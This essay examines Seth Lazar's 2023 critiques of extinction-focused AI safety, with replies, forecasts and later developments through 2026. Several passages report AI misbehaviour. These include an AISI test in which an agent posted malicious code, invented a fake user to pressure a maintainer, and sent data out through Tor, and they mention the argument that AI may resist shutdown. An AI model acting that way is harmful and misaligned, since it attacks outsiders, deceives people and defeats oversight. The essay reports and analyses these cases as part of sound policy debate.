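# Seth Lazar's critique of extinction-focused AI safety, with Jeremy Howard, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson

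## The 2023 extinction statement and the two responses

AI safety is the field of research that tries to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Several of its leading figures, and the heads of several leading AI companies, think the gravest such harm would be human extinction and want governments to make preventing it a global priority. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar co-wrote two short pieces arguing against letting that fear, and the engineering research that goes with it, set the agenda. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023) responded to a one-sentence public statement on extinction signed by hundreds of scientists and public figures. Six weeks later, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson 2023), published in the journal *Science*, argued that the technical research programme companies and governments were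 turning to was inadequate.

### Kinds of risk

People in this debate use a handful of terms loosely, and some of the quarrel comes from that.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. The usual example is a rogue AI that escapes human control, pursues its own goals, and kills everyone because people stand in its way. Existential risk includes extinction, but also any permanent collapse or permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves survivors. A world dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make its overthrow permanently impossible would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

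Misuse is harm done by people who use AI maliciously, recklessly or negligently. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation behind the extinction statement, gave the example of someone using AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). Present harms are the damage that deployed AI systems already do. One example is a hiring program that marks down applicants from one ethnic group because it learned from the records of past recruiters who did the same.

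One event can fall under more than one of these terms, because "extinction" describes an outcome, "misuse" a cause and "present" a date. For example, if a terrorist group designed a virus with the help of AI and it killed everyone, that would be both misuse and extinction, even though no AI had rebelled against humans.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and by the following spring officials in Washington and London had begun to write about the worst-case risks of AI. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), a plan for federally funded research published in May, has one paragraph on long-term risks. It mentions the "existential risk" that might come with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking. It also lists two less dramatic worries,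 that AI may become so entangled with daily life that large failures are impossible to foresee, and that a system may learn to hit its numerical targets without doing the task they stand for. It describes all these risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research. By comparison, the plan devotes about four pages to the ethical, legal and social side of AI, including bias, privacy and the future of work.

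On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint account they issued afterwards, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats".

Lazar and colleagues almost certainly have these two texts in mind when they open their essay by citing Downing Street and a White House strategy document as signs that extinction risk "went mainstream" in 2023. This slightly overstates the case. The risk had appeared in official documents by May 2023, but both governments used the broader word "existential" in these passages, and neither gave it more than a phrase.

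### The statement of 30 May

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published the *Statement on AI Risk* as a single sentence of 22 words. The *Statement on AI Risk* calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date, account of how AI might kill everyone, or proposal for what to do about it, so people who disagree on all four points can still sign.

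The Center for AI Safety introduced the statement with a preamble more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In it, the Center acknowledged that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing a broad range of "important and urgent risks from AI", but said people still found it hard to speak up about the most severe ones. It hoped to open up that discussion and create common knowledge, meaning that worried experts would know their colleagues were worried too, and would know that their colleagues knew the same about them.

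The Center for AI Safety never claimed that extinction was the only AI risk worth attention, nor did it rank extinction above the others. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to deal with harms that people were already feeling. Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and said that industry and governments needed to "also seriously confront" the threat to human existence. But he wanted them to confront it with the same level of effort that the world had put into preventing nuclear war.

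The signatories drew as much notice as the one-sentence statement. The heads of the three companies that had met Sunak six days earlier all signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Both had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the Center for AI Safety counted them as the two most cited living computer scientists. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and executives of Microsoft and Google, but not the leaders of Meta.

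Lazar and his co-authors would call this an "AI power list". The label fits the company heads, but it fits other signatories less well. The Center for AI Safety also lists the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief, none of whom had an AI company to protect. Gillian Hadfield, a Toronto professor who signed, later wrote a paper with Lazar on the infrastructure that AI agents will need.

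### The essay of 30 May

Lazar was then a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University, and had worked on the ethics of war before turning to AI. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists the book *Sparing Civilians* (2016) and many papers on risk, killing in self-defence and what a person may do when unsure of the facts. He was therefore familiar with the question of how much weight to give a harm that is enormous but uncertain. From 2018 to 2021 he led a university project called Humanising Machine Intelligence. He also founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab, or MINT Lab. The Knight First Amendment Institute's biography of him, *Seth Lazar*, describes the lab's subject as the "normative philosophy of computing", the study of right and wrong in how people build and use computers. According to the MINT Lab, he is now a professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Government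 and Policy and keeps a chair in Australia.

His two co-authors, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, work with the technology directly. Howard is a data scientist, entrepreneur and founding researcher of fast.ai, an institute that exists to make deep learning, the method behind current AI, "more accessible", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Jeremy Howard*. He earlier founded Enlitic, the first company to apply deep learning to medicine. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, where he directs the Center for Information Technology Policy. Princeton's *Bio* credits him with some of the first work to show that machine learning reproduces cultural stereotypes, and with a project that uncovered how companies collect and use personal information. He has since become well known for co-writing the book *AI Snake Oil* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

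The three published their answer, about 900 words long, on the fast.ai site on the same day as the statement, and also ran it in Narayanan's newsletter. They conclude that reducing the risk of extinction from AI is not a global priority, because a global priority has to be among both the most important and the most urgent problems humanity faces, and other AI risks are as important and "much more urgent". They want governments and the public to build institutions that reduce the risks of existing AI and better prepare society for new ones. They support this with two further arguments, one about how far off runaway AI is and one about the power that AI companies stand to gain from the alarm.

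Lazar and colleagues do not deny that AI could kill everyone, though their essay's title could be read that way. They write that the year's advances may have raised the probability that some future system will "go rogue and wipe out humanity". They want possible extreme risks to be part of the public conversation, but not to dominate it. They accept the precautionary principle, which says to act against a serious possible harm before it is proven, and they call for concrete steps to anticipate dangers that have not yet appeared.

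They are also concerned about advanced AI. They ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating "god-like AI" at all, which is a more radical question than anything the Center put to its signatories.

These concessions narrow the disagreement. Hendrycks granted that present harms need attention now, and the essayists granted that extinction is possible and worth some precaution. They still disagree about whether extinction from AI now ranks among the world's most serious problems, alongside nuclear war. Neither side put a number on the risk, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

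In the essay, Lazar and colleagues call the phrase "risks from AI" ambiguous but say that it implies "an autonomous rogue agent". They then object that the signatories have overlooked the "rogue human", their name for the person who misuses AI. Their interpretation is a reasonable guess about what many signatories feared most, but it is too narrow for the statement itself, which covers extinction from AI by any route. When Hendrycks listed the paths to large-scale disaster for the press that week, he included engineered bioweapons. Arguing that misuse is more likely than rogue AI therefore challenges one account of how extinction might happen, but doesn't refute the statement if misuse could itself lead to extinction.

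### The *Science* editorial of 14 July

By midsummer governments were spending money on AI safety, or said they were. Lazar and Nelson cite the £100 million that Britain had just put into a Foundation Model Taskforce, along with its plan to host a summit on AI safety. (Foundation models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data and usable for many different tasks; the models behind ChatGPT are the familiar case.)

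The stated emphasis of that £100 million shifted toward safety within eight weeks. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, dated 24 April, presented the fund mainly as a way to build national capability, spread the use of AI through the economy and improve public services. The money was to go into infrastructure and procurement. Safety was one of the aims, partly because public trust in these systems would speed their adoption. On 18 June, the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth, an investor and AI analyst, would chair the body, and that a key focus would now be safety research ahead of the summit. Lazar and Nelson were right that officials were setting research priorities that summer, and those priorities could evidently still change.

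Meanwhile, companies were dismissing staff who dealt with the harms of existing products. Many worked in "trust and safety", which handles abuse, fraud and dangerous content on a platform, and others worked on AI ethics teams. ABC 17 News' *'It's an especially bad time'* reports that Twitter eliminated its teams for security, public policy and human rights issues after Elon Musk bought it, and that Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, laid off people who worked on responsible AI. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that Microsoft let its whole ethics and society team go but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. In late May, Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023) relayed a CNBC report that Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Twitter had all "drastically reduced" such teams.

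The cuts are well attested, and the reporting suggests that the companies made them to save money. Microsoft cut its ethics team in a round of 10,000 redundancies, and Fortune (2023) put the total for the technology industry at more than 300,000 since the previous year. Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet both made cuts, and executives of Microsoft and Google signed the extinction statement. Meta also cut its teams, though none of its leaders had signed.

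Alondra Nelson, a sociologist of science and technology at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy between 2021 and 2023, for part of that time as its acting director. She led the work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, according to the Institute's *Alondra Nelson*. The White House lists the document's five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation when an automated system is in use, and access to a human alternative. All five concern what people can expect from AI systems that already exist.

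*Science* published Nelson's one-page piece with Lazar on 14 July 2023 (volume 381, page 138), and the bibliographic record classes it as editorial material. They criticize technical AI safety, research that seeks safety mainly by changing or testing the AI system itself. They write that the "prevailing technical agenda" is inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies the system together with the people and institutions around it, "can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI". Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, on his lab's site, makes the weaker claim that more sociotechnical work is needed, which is much easier to defend.

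A person can accept the thesis of either piece and reject the other, though readers often conflate the two because they share an author, appeared within months of each other and have a similar tone. In the May essay, Lazar and his co-authors disputed the priority given to extinction. In the July editorial, he and Nelson disputed a research agenda and the right of a few companies and specialists to set it, and they argued that a better agenda should cover potential dangers as well as current ones. Someone who thinks extinction is the most urgent problem, but that no technical fix will prevent it without laws, liability and public control over the companies, would reject the essay and accept the editorial. An engineer who finds extinction far-fetched, and who would fix a biased hiring program by retraining it and leaving the employer alone, would do the opposite. Evidence about how soon AI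 could become lethal therefore matters much more to the essay's argument than to the editorial's.

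## Is extinction from AI an urgent priority?

Lazar and colleagues argued against the extinction statement in a few quick paragraphs. Written out as premises, their case looks like this:

1. A global priority must be among both the most important and the most urgent problems that humanity faces.
2. Most people who signed the statement believe that runaway AI is "a way off yet" and will take a major scientific advance that nobody can foresee.
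3. A danger that waits on such an advance is not urgent.
4. Other risks from AI, such as growing inequality and the loss of freedom to governments and corporations, are as important as extinction and much more urgent.
5. So the other risks should come first, and preventing extinction from AI is not a global priority.

They leave the third premise unspoken, but the argument needs it, because otherwise the signatories' beliefs about dates have no bearing on urgency.

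They also argue that if the signatories believe existing systems "or their immediate successors" might kill everyone, company heads should shut their data centres and hand everything over to national governments, and researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. Signatories who don't believe this have conceded that the danger is distant and therefore, on this argument, not urgent.

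Much of this argument rests on a guess about what the signatories believed, and Lazar and colleagues cite no survey of them. Even if the guess is correct, it shows only that they called for urgent action on something they privately thought could wait, and the danger might still be closer than they believed.

### Is extinction worse than the other harms?

The essay gives little support for its claim that other AI risks are "as important", and a direct reply on a personal blog attacked that claim first. The blogger mentions interviewing experts for The AGI Show, the podcast of software engineer Soroush Pour. Pour argued that extinction is in a class of its own because it is terminal, while humanity can recover from inequality or concentrated power.

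For most present harms, he is right about severity. A bank can retrain a lending program that turns down too many black applicants and compensate the people it refused. Some of them will have lost a house or a business for good, but society survives and can treat later applicants better.

Concentrated power is a poor example of a recoverable harm, though. Past tyrannies fell because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, workers went on strike, a ruler died without an agreed heir or a foreign army invaded. A regime with automated weapons and machines in place of workers could do without those soldiers and workers, and a world government would have no foreign army to fear. Nobody knows whether AI could really make a tyranny permanent. If it did, that tyranny would belong beside extinction by Pour's own test. Survivors would still have some chance of recovery, since a regime that looks permanent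 may turn out not to be.

"Important" can also mean two things. If it means severity, very little is as important as everyone dying. If it means severity multiplied by probability, the answer depends on how likely extinction is, and Lazar and colleagues don't give a probability. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which many ordinary problems exceed, while a one-in-a-hundred chance comes to 80 million. Counting the future generations who would never live makes both figures far larger.

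### When a harm arrives and when work on it must start

Pour's reply on urgency is stronger. He pointed out that urgency depends on how hard a problem will be to solve as well as on when it arrives. He cited three signatories' forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as evidence on timing: Hassabis expected it within a decade, Hinton within 20 years and Altman in the first half of the century. These forecasts mostly fit the essayists' guess that the signatories thought runaway AI was some way off, but they don't support the unspoken premise that a distant danger can wait.

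If, for example, a danger is 20 years off and preparing for it takes 25 years, the work should have started five years ago. But if a harm will arrive next year and takes a week to fix, the work can wait for months.

An advance that nobody can foresee may still be near. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. The average wait is then 20 years, but there is a 23% chance that it comes within five. Lazar and colleagues treat the unpredictability of the advance as a reason to give other risks more weight now, but it is at least as good a reason to start work on extinction risk early.

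Their position has a decent defence, because lead time only matters if work done today will help, and it may not help much if nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like. If 15 of the 25 years' work can't begin until engineers have seen the design, starting now gains less than it seems. Lazar and colleagues say people can reduce the risks of existing systems without waiting for an unpredictable advance, and they ask why anyone should trust society to manage future AI if it won't manage the AI it has. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, a short summary of the essay, goes further and presents work on better-understood risks as the best way to avoid existential risk.

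Some of that practice would carry over. Inspectors who learn to audit a hiring program will be better at auditing something more dangerous, and a law that makes companies report accidents covers both small and large ones. But regulators usually learn by investigating failures and then changing the rules, which they couldn't do after extinction. Practice on today's systems also doesn't guarantee a method for controlling much more capable ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. If Anthropic's own specialists can't say how long the work will take, it isn't safe to conclude that there is time to spare.

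### How likely must a catastrophe be before it deserves attention?

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) approaches urgency through risk management in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", not Lazar and colleagues.

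Price takes a rough standard from commercial aviation. Airlines run about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or around one per 10 million flights. He suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill the whole species. People therefore need to be almost certain that the danger is absent before setting it aside, but need much less evidence to keep discussing it.

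An obvious objection is that this principle would forbid nearly anything, since a person can always invent a disaster big enough to make a tiny probability count. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price says the worry is fair in general but doesn't apply here, because AI experts give probabilities that are "very far from tiny".

Price's argument counts more against the *Nature* editorial than against the essay. Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks in the conversation and accepted the precautionary principle, so they had already met Price's standard for attention. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, also argues from uncertainty to precaution, but he is answering people who feel sure there is no danger, and the essayists did not feel sure of that. A risk can deserve attention without being a global priority, as with asteroids, which governments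 track but don't rank alongside nuclear war. The aviation figure is also hard to apply, because a flight is a natural unit of risk and AI has no obvious equivalent. The unit could be a year, a new model or the whole history of the technology.

However, the more likely extinction is, the stronger the case for making it a priority and not just giving it attention. If there were a one in ten chance of everyone dying within a decade, it would be hard to think of a higher priority.

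### How distant the danger looks in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's original chart had shown the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, and the update found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

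The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Work inside companies is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google, counting only tasks that models completed 80% of the time, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Models are also weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

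None of this measures the ability to kill anyone, but it bears on the essay's claim that a "significant scientific advance" stands between existing systems and runaway AI. AI systems now do part of the research that produces such advances. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the gain. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as they disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is even roughly right, our inability to foresee the next advance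 is little reason to think it is far off.

Some of the people who work most closely on AI risk no longer describe it as distant. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In November he told a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *‘Sock puppets’*. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1% and said it had moved from hypothetical to "pretty severe".

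By takeover Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" and people would be powerless to stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. So he is warning of an existential catastrophe that may or may not include extinction. His figures are one expert's judgement, and other experts would give much lower ones. But Lazar and colleagues rested their case on what worried experts believed about timing, and by late 2026 a prominent one believed close to the opposite.

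### If they believe it, why don't they stop?

Pour responded to the shutdown dilemma by arguing that no company can solve the problem by stopping alone. He compared the race to the prisoner's dilemma. Two firms would be safer if both stopped, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue. If the more careful firm drops out, a less careful one takes the lead. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the same reason when the company loosened its safety policy in 2026, telling reporters that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026).

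This shows that a person can sincerely fear AI and still build it. It justifies a particular company only if that company is more careful than its rivals, which every firm can believe about itself, and if its presence doesn't speed up the race.

The coordination reply also addresses only half of the demand. Lazar and colleagues told the companies to stop and to hand everything to national governments. Unlike a firm, a government can make all the firms under its jurisdiction stop together. The usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma is an outside authority that enforces the agreement, so Pour's argument is an argument for government action. He drew that conclusion himself and proposed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

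Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have called for measures that would still leave AI systems in private hands. Amodei wants mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June 2026, the company said that AI labs, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

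A handover might turn a race between companies into a race between states, and it would give a few governments the kind of power that Lazar and colleagues fear. Someone who believes extinction is imminent could reject a handover for these reasons without being inconsistent, but should then offer the public another plan for making everyone stop.

The dilemma also omits a position that many worried researchers hold. Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, but he considers the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He fears what could follow if AI systems build their own successors. Someone with those beliefs has good reason to work on the problem now without destroying today's models. As AI research speeds up, though, today's models get closer to the dangerous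 ones, and the demand to stop becomes harder to put off. Christiano thinks the labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their systems and research secrets from theft.

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, organised another that accused the company of inconsistency. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also reports a charge from the Center's announcement that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN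 #86*. Price was among the signatories.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that four of Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and Kaplan, had signed the Center's 2023 statement. The Center's complaint resembles the one Lazar and colleagues made that year, but the Center takes the danger as real and blames Anthropic for rushing towards it, while Lazar and colleagues took the companies' failure to stop as a sign that the signatories didn't really think the danger was near.

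### Lazar's views since 2023

Lazar has changed his view considerably on how far ahead people should look. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) complained that researchers had split into two camps, one that saw only familiar harms in new systems and another that looked past them to human extinction. He wanted researchers to address the "middle ground", especially agents built on language models, which carry out long tasks without supervision. He expected these agents to affect society within five to ten years.

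Lazar still thought fears of extinction were speculative. He repeated a milder form of the 2023 dilemma, saying that people who call for immediate action are "too often vague" about whether the risk comes from existing systems and their near descendants or from an advance that has not happened. But he warned that the next generation of models might make autonomous cyber attackers possible, which would be "pretty catastrophic" even without a science-fiction rogue AI. Two years later, in a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site and invented a fake user to press the human maintainer to accept it, as Field describes.

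In April 2025 Lazar published a full defence of looking ahead. He argued that ethicists should try to anticipate a technology's effects when four conditions hold:

- the technology is progressing rapidly;
- a discovery in the laboratory could reach the whole of society quickly;
- the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad;
- people have some means of influencing which outcome they get.

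He thought AI met all four, though he called the second contentious, since Narayanan was by then arguing that new technologies spread slowly.

To limit speculation, Lazar proposed staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know of today's AI and institutions. An ethicist working within it asks what dangers and opportunities would follow if systems gained a certain ability in a world much like the present one, rather than predicting what will happen. He thought that speculating beyond the horizon was usually a bad strategy, because it seldom leads to any particular action and better evidence will soon replace it.

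Near the end of that essay, Lazar concluded that transformative AI, meaning systems with unprecedented abilities that rapidly change every part of society, probably falls inside the horizon, although most of the essay seems to suggest otherwise. He saw a real prospect of such AI within a decade, expected its design to resemble that of existing systems, and thought the companies then at the frontier would probably build it, so people could already influence it. He called preparing for it both feasible and urgent. He also wrote that future risks might be morally more serious than current ones and that it would be irrational to dismiss the possibility out of hand.

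The 2023 argument put other risks first because the danger of extinction would arise only after an advance that nobody could anticipate. By 2025 Lazar thought that the systems most likely to transform society would resemble the ones researchers could already study, which undercuts the most important step in that argument. He had not joined the extinction camp, however. He criticised much of its theory for deducing the end of humanity from the nature of superintelligence alone, without accounting for the world in which people would build it.

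Lazar's slides for a 2026 talk, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, are blunter. He wrote that "AGI might kill us all" and told his audience not to downplay the possibility just because it sounds like science fiction. He "can't rule out" autonomous superintelligence. He thinks it is plausibly beyond the reach of current designs, but advises people not to bet against it. His own laboratory's question is what happens if AGI doesn't kill everyone. He worries that governments will centralise authority to control dangerous AI, and will damage liberal democracy by doing so. That worry is in tension with the 2023 demand that frightened executives hand everything to national governments, though he and his co-authors may have meant the demand more as a test of sincerity than as a policy.

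Lazar is no longer confident that the most consequential AI will require an unforeseeable breakthrough. He still thinks extinction should not crowd out everything else, fears concentrated power, and asks whether anyone should build these systems at all. He has not retracted the 2023 essay, which already allowed that AI might wipe out humanity, and he has not said that preventing extinction should be a global priority.

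But his reason for spending little time on it has changed. On the governance side, the slides describe preventing extinction as mostly a matter of "implementation and political will", which is "totally feasible", "likely to be stuffed up" and not very interesting for a philosopher. That is a fair reason for a philosopher to work on something else. Still, a danger that could kill everyone, and that governments could prevent if they had the will, is a strong candidate for a global priority.

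## Does a focus on extinction make other AI risks worse?

In 2023, Lazar and colleagues also wrote that focusing on a rogue AI "might exacerbate the more likely risks", an objection that doesn't depend on how soon AI could kill everyone. They believed that people using AI would cause any given harm before a rogue AI did, and that the rules industry leaders wanted would make those leaders more powerful. Other critics added that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

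### Would people do the damage first?

Lazar and colleagues wrote that any harm a rogue AI might do is "far more likely at a much earlier stage" through a "rogue human" with AI's help. They gave no argument for this, but one is easy to supply. Suppose making a new virus takes ten steps and an AI system can do seven. The system can't make the virus alone, but it is already dangerous if it helps someone who has the laboratory skills for the other three. Since a person can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, a person with AI should be able to do any given harm at least as early as AI alone, and there are already many fraudsters, terrorists and hostile governments that could use such help.

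A harm is also more likely if someone wants to cause it. Many people want to steal money, but hardly anyone wants to kill the whole human race. A rogue AI wouldn't need to hate anyone to do it. According to a standard argument for the danger, a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, so it may resist people who try to switch it off. If that is right, the rogue-human claim is convincing for fraud, propaganda and sabotage, but much weaker for extinction.

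Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined a more ambitious version, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. They put it together from critics' remarks in the media and were not answering Lazar and colleagues. In outline:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only where people fail, through ignorance, carelessness, selfishness or malice.
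2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

They doubt the first step. Several research groups, unaware of one another, might each do something sensible and produce results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could reply that combining results without checking them is itself a human failing. But by that reasoning every technological accident results from a human failing, and the advice to reduce human failings becomes too vague to use. Someone has to work out which failings matter, and that may require studying takeover scenarios, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

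They also ask why society couldn't work on both, and whether people can correct their failings well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another eminent AI researcher, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

The doubt about the first step doesn't apply to Lazar and colleagues, who said that misuse was more likely and would come earlier, not that every catastrophe requires it. The charge of triviality does apply, because they counted negligent and reckless users as rogue humans, and a company that runs a system it can't control is surely negligent. On that definition, nearly every rogue AI involves a rogue human, so there is no point in asking which is more likely. The claim is informative only if "rogue human" means someone who sets out to do harm with AI or knowingly takes the risk.

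Two cases from 2026 show the difference. In August, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia whose users were promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). In this case, people set the aim and used the chatbot as a tool.

The other case is the UK safety test in which an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered this when their monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They declared a security incident and stopped the related tests. The models had taken 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But the testers had given the models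 internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and they weren't sure to what extent the agent thought the exercise was fictional.

This incident can fairly be described as either AI misbehavior or human carelessness. It happened under unusual conditions and is not evidence about extinction, but it makes it harder to treat misuse as a current problem and uncontrolled AI as a much later one. The two problems also need different remedies. A company can ban a propagandist's account, but an agent that attacks strangers during a test needs better training and tighter confinement.

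Lazar has since worked on a danger that combines them. In a 2025 paper listed by MINT Lab, Tim Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous cyber agents built for the military could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A government would deliberately release such an agent, which would then act without supervision.

### Who gains from rules against rogue AI?

Lazar and colleagues wrote that industry leaders calling for regulation of future rogue AI had proposed measures that would "further cement their power". They compared these executives to Prometheus, who gave people fire in Greek myth, but said the executives also want to profit from the fire and be trusted to put it out.

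Soroush Pour, in his reply to the essay, took this as an accusation of bad faith. He pointed out that academic signatories such as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had little to gain, and that Hinton had given up a lucrative job at Google to speak freely. Some people at the companies had also worried about the risk long before they had a lead to protect. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, and an OpenAI co-founder was publishing safety research in 2016. Pour found it absurd that a chief executive would promote a product by saying it could wipe out humanity. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their risks.

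This is good evidence that many signatories were sincere. It is weaker evidence for the company heads, since an executive can fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his firm. But a rule's effects don't depend on the motives of whoever proposed it. A $10 million licence to build AI would keep out small rivals whether its proposer was greedy or frightened. Requiring outside testing of only the few most expensive models would do nearly the opposite, because it would burden the leading companies but not newcomers. The charge therefore has to be checked against particular rules, and Lazar and colleagues didn't name any.

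Howard did so six weeks later. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, attacked a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps licences to develop them. He noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors. But his main argument doesn't depend on their motives:

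1. An AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
2. A regulator who wants that guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and let them use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT.
3. Staff inside the companies keep full access. They can study and retrain the model and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead grows.
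4. Everyone else who wants power then has a strong reason to steal the model, infiltrate the company or spend the $100 million or so that training a rival cost at the time.
5. Governments can stop this only with very intrusive surveillance, because people could pool ordinary gaming computers to train a model.

Howard thought that licensing would do only modest harm if AI progress stalled. He feared licensing most if AI became the most powerful technology in history, which also worried the signatories. They can't answer him just by arguing that AI will be powerful, since that strengthens his argument too.

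Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI instead of its development, to hold people liable for the harm they do with it, and to require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He reasoned that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This argument is harder to defend for agents than it was for chatbots. The AISI incident happened in a test, before any customer was involved. Howard could call a test a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to cover tests inside the laboratory, and his distinction between use and development would mostly disappear.

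He also favoured open-source models because he thought most people are decent and would use them to find and counter threats. That works when defenders can respond quickly. Programmers can sometimes patch a software flaw within days, but a new virus could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine, even if many well-meaning biologists had access to the same model.

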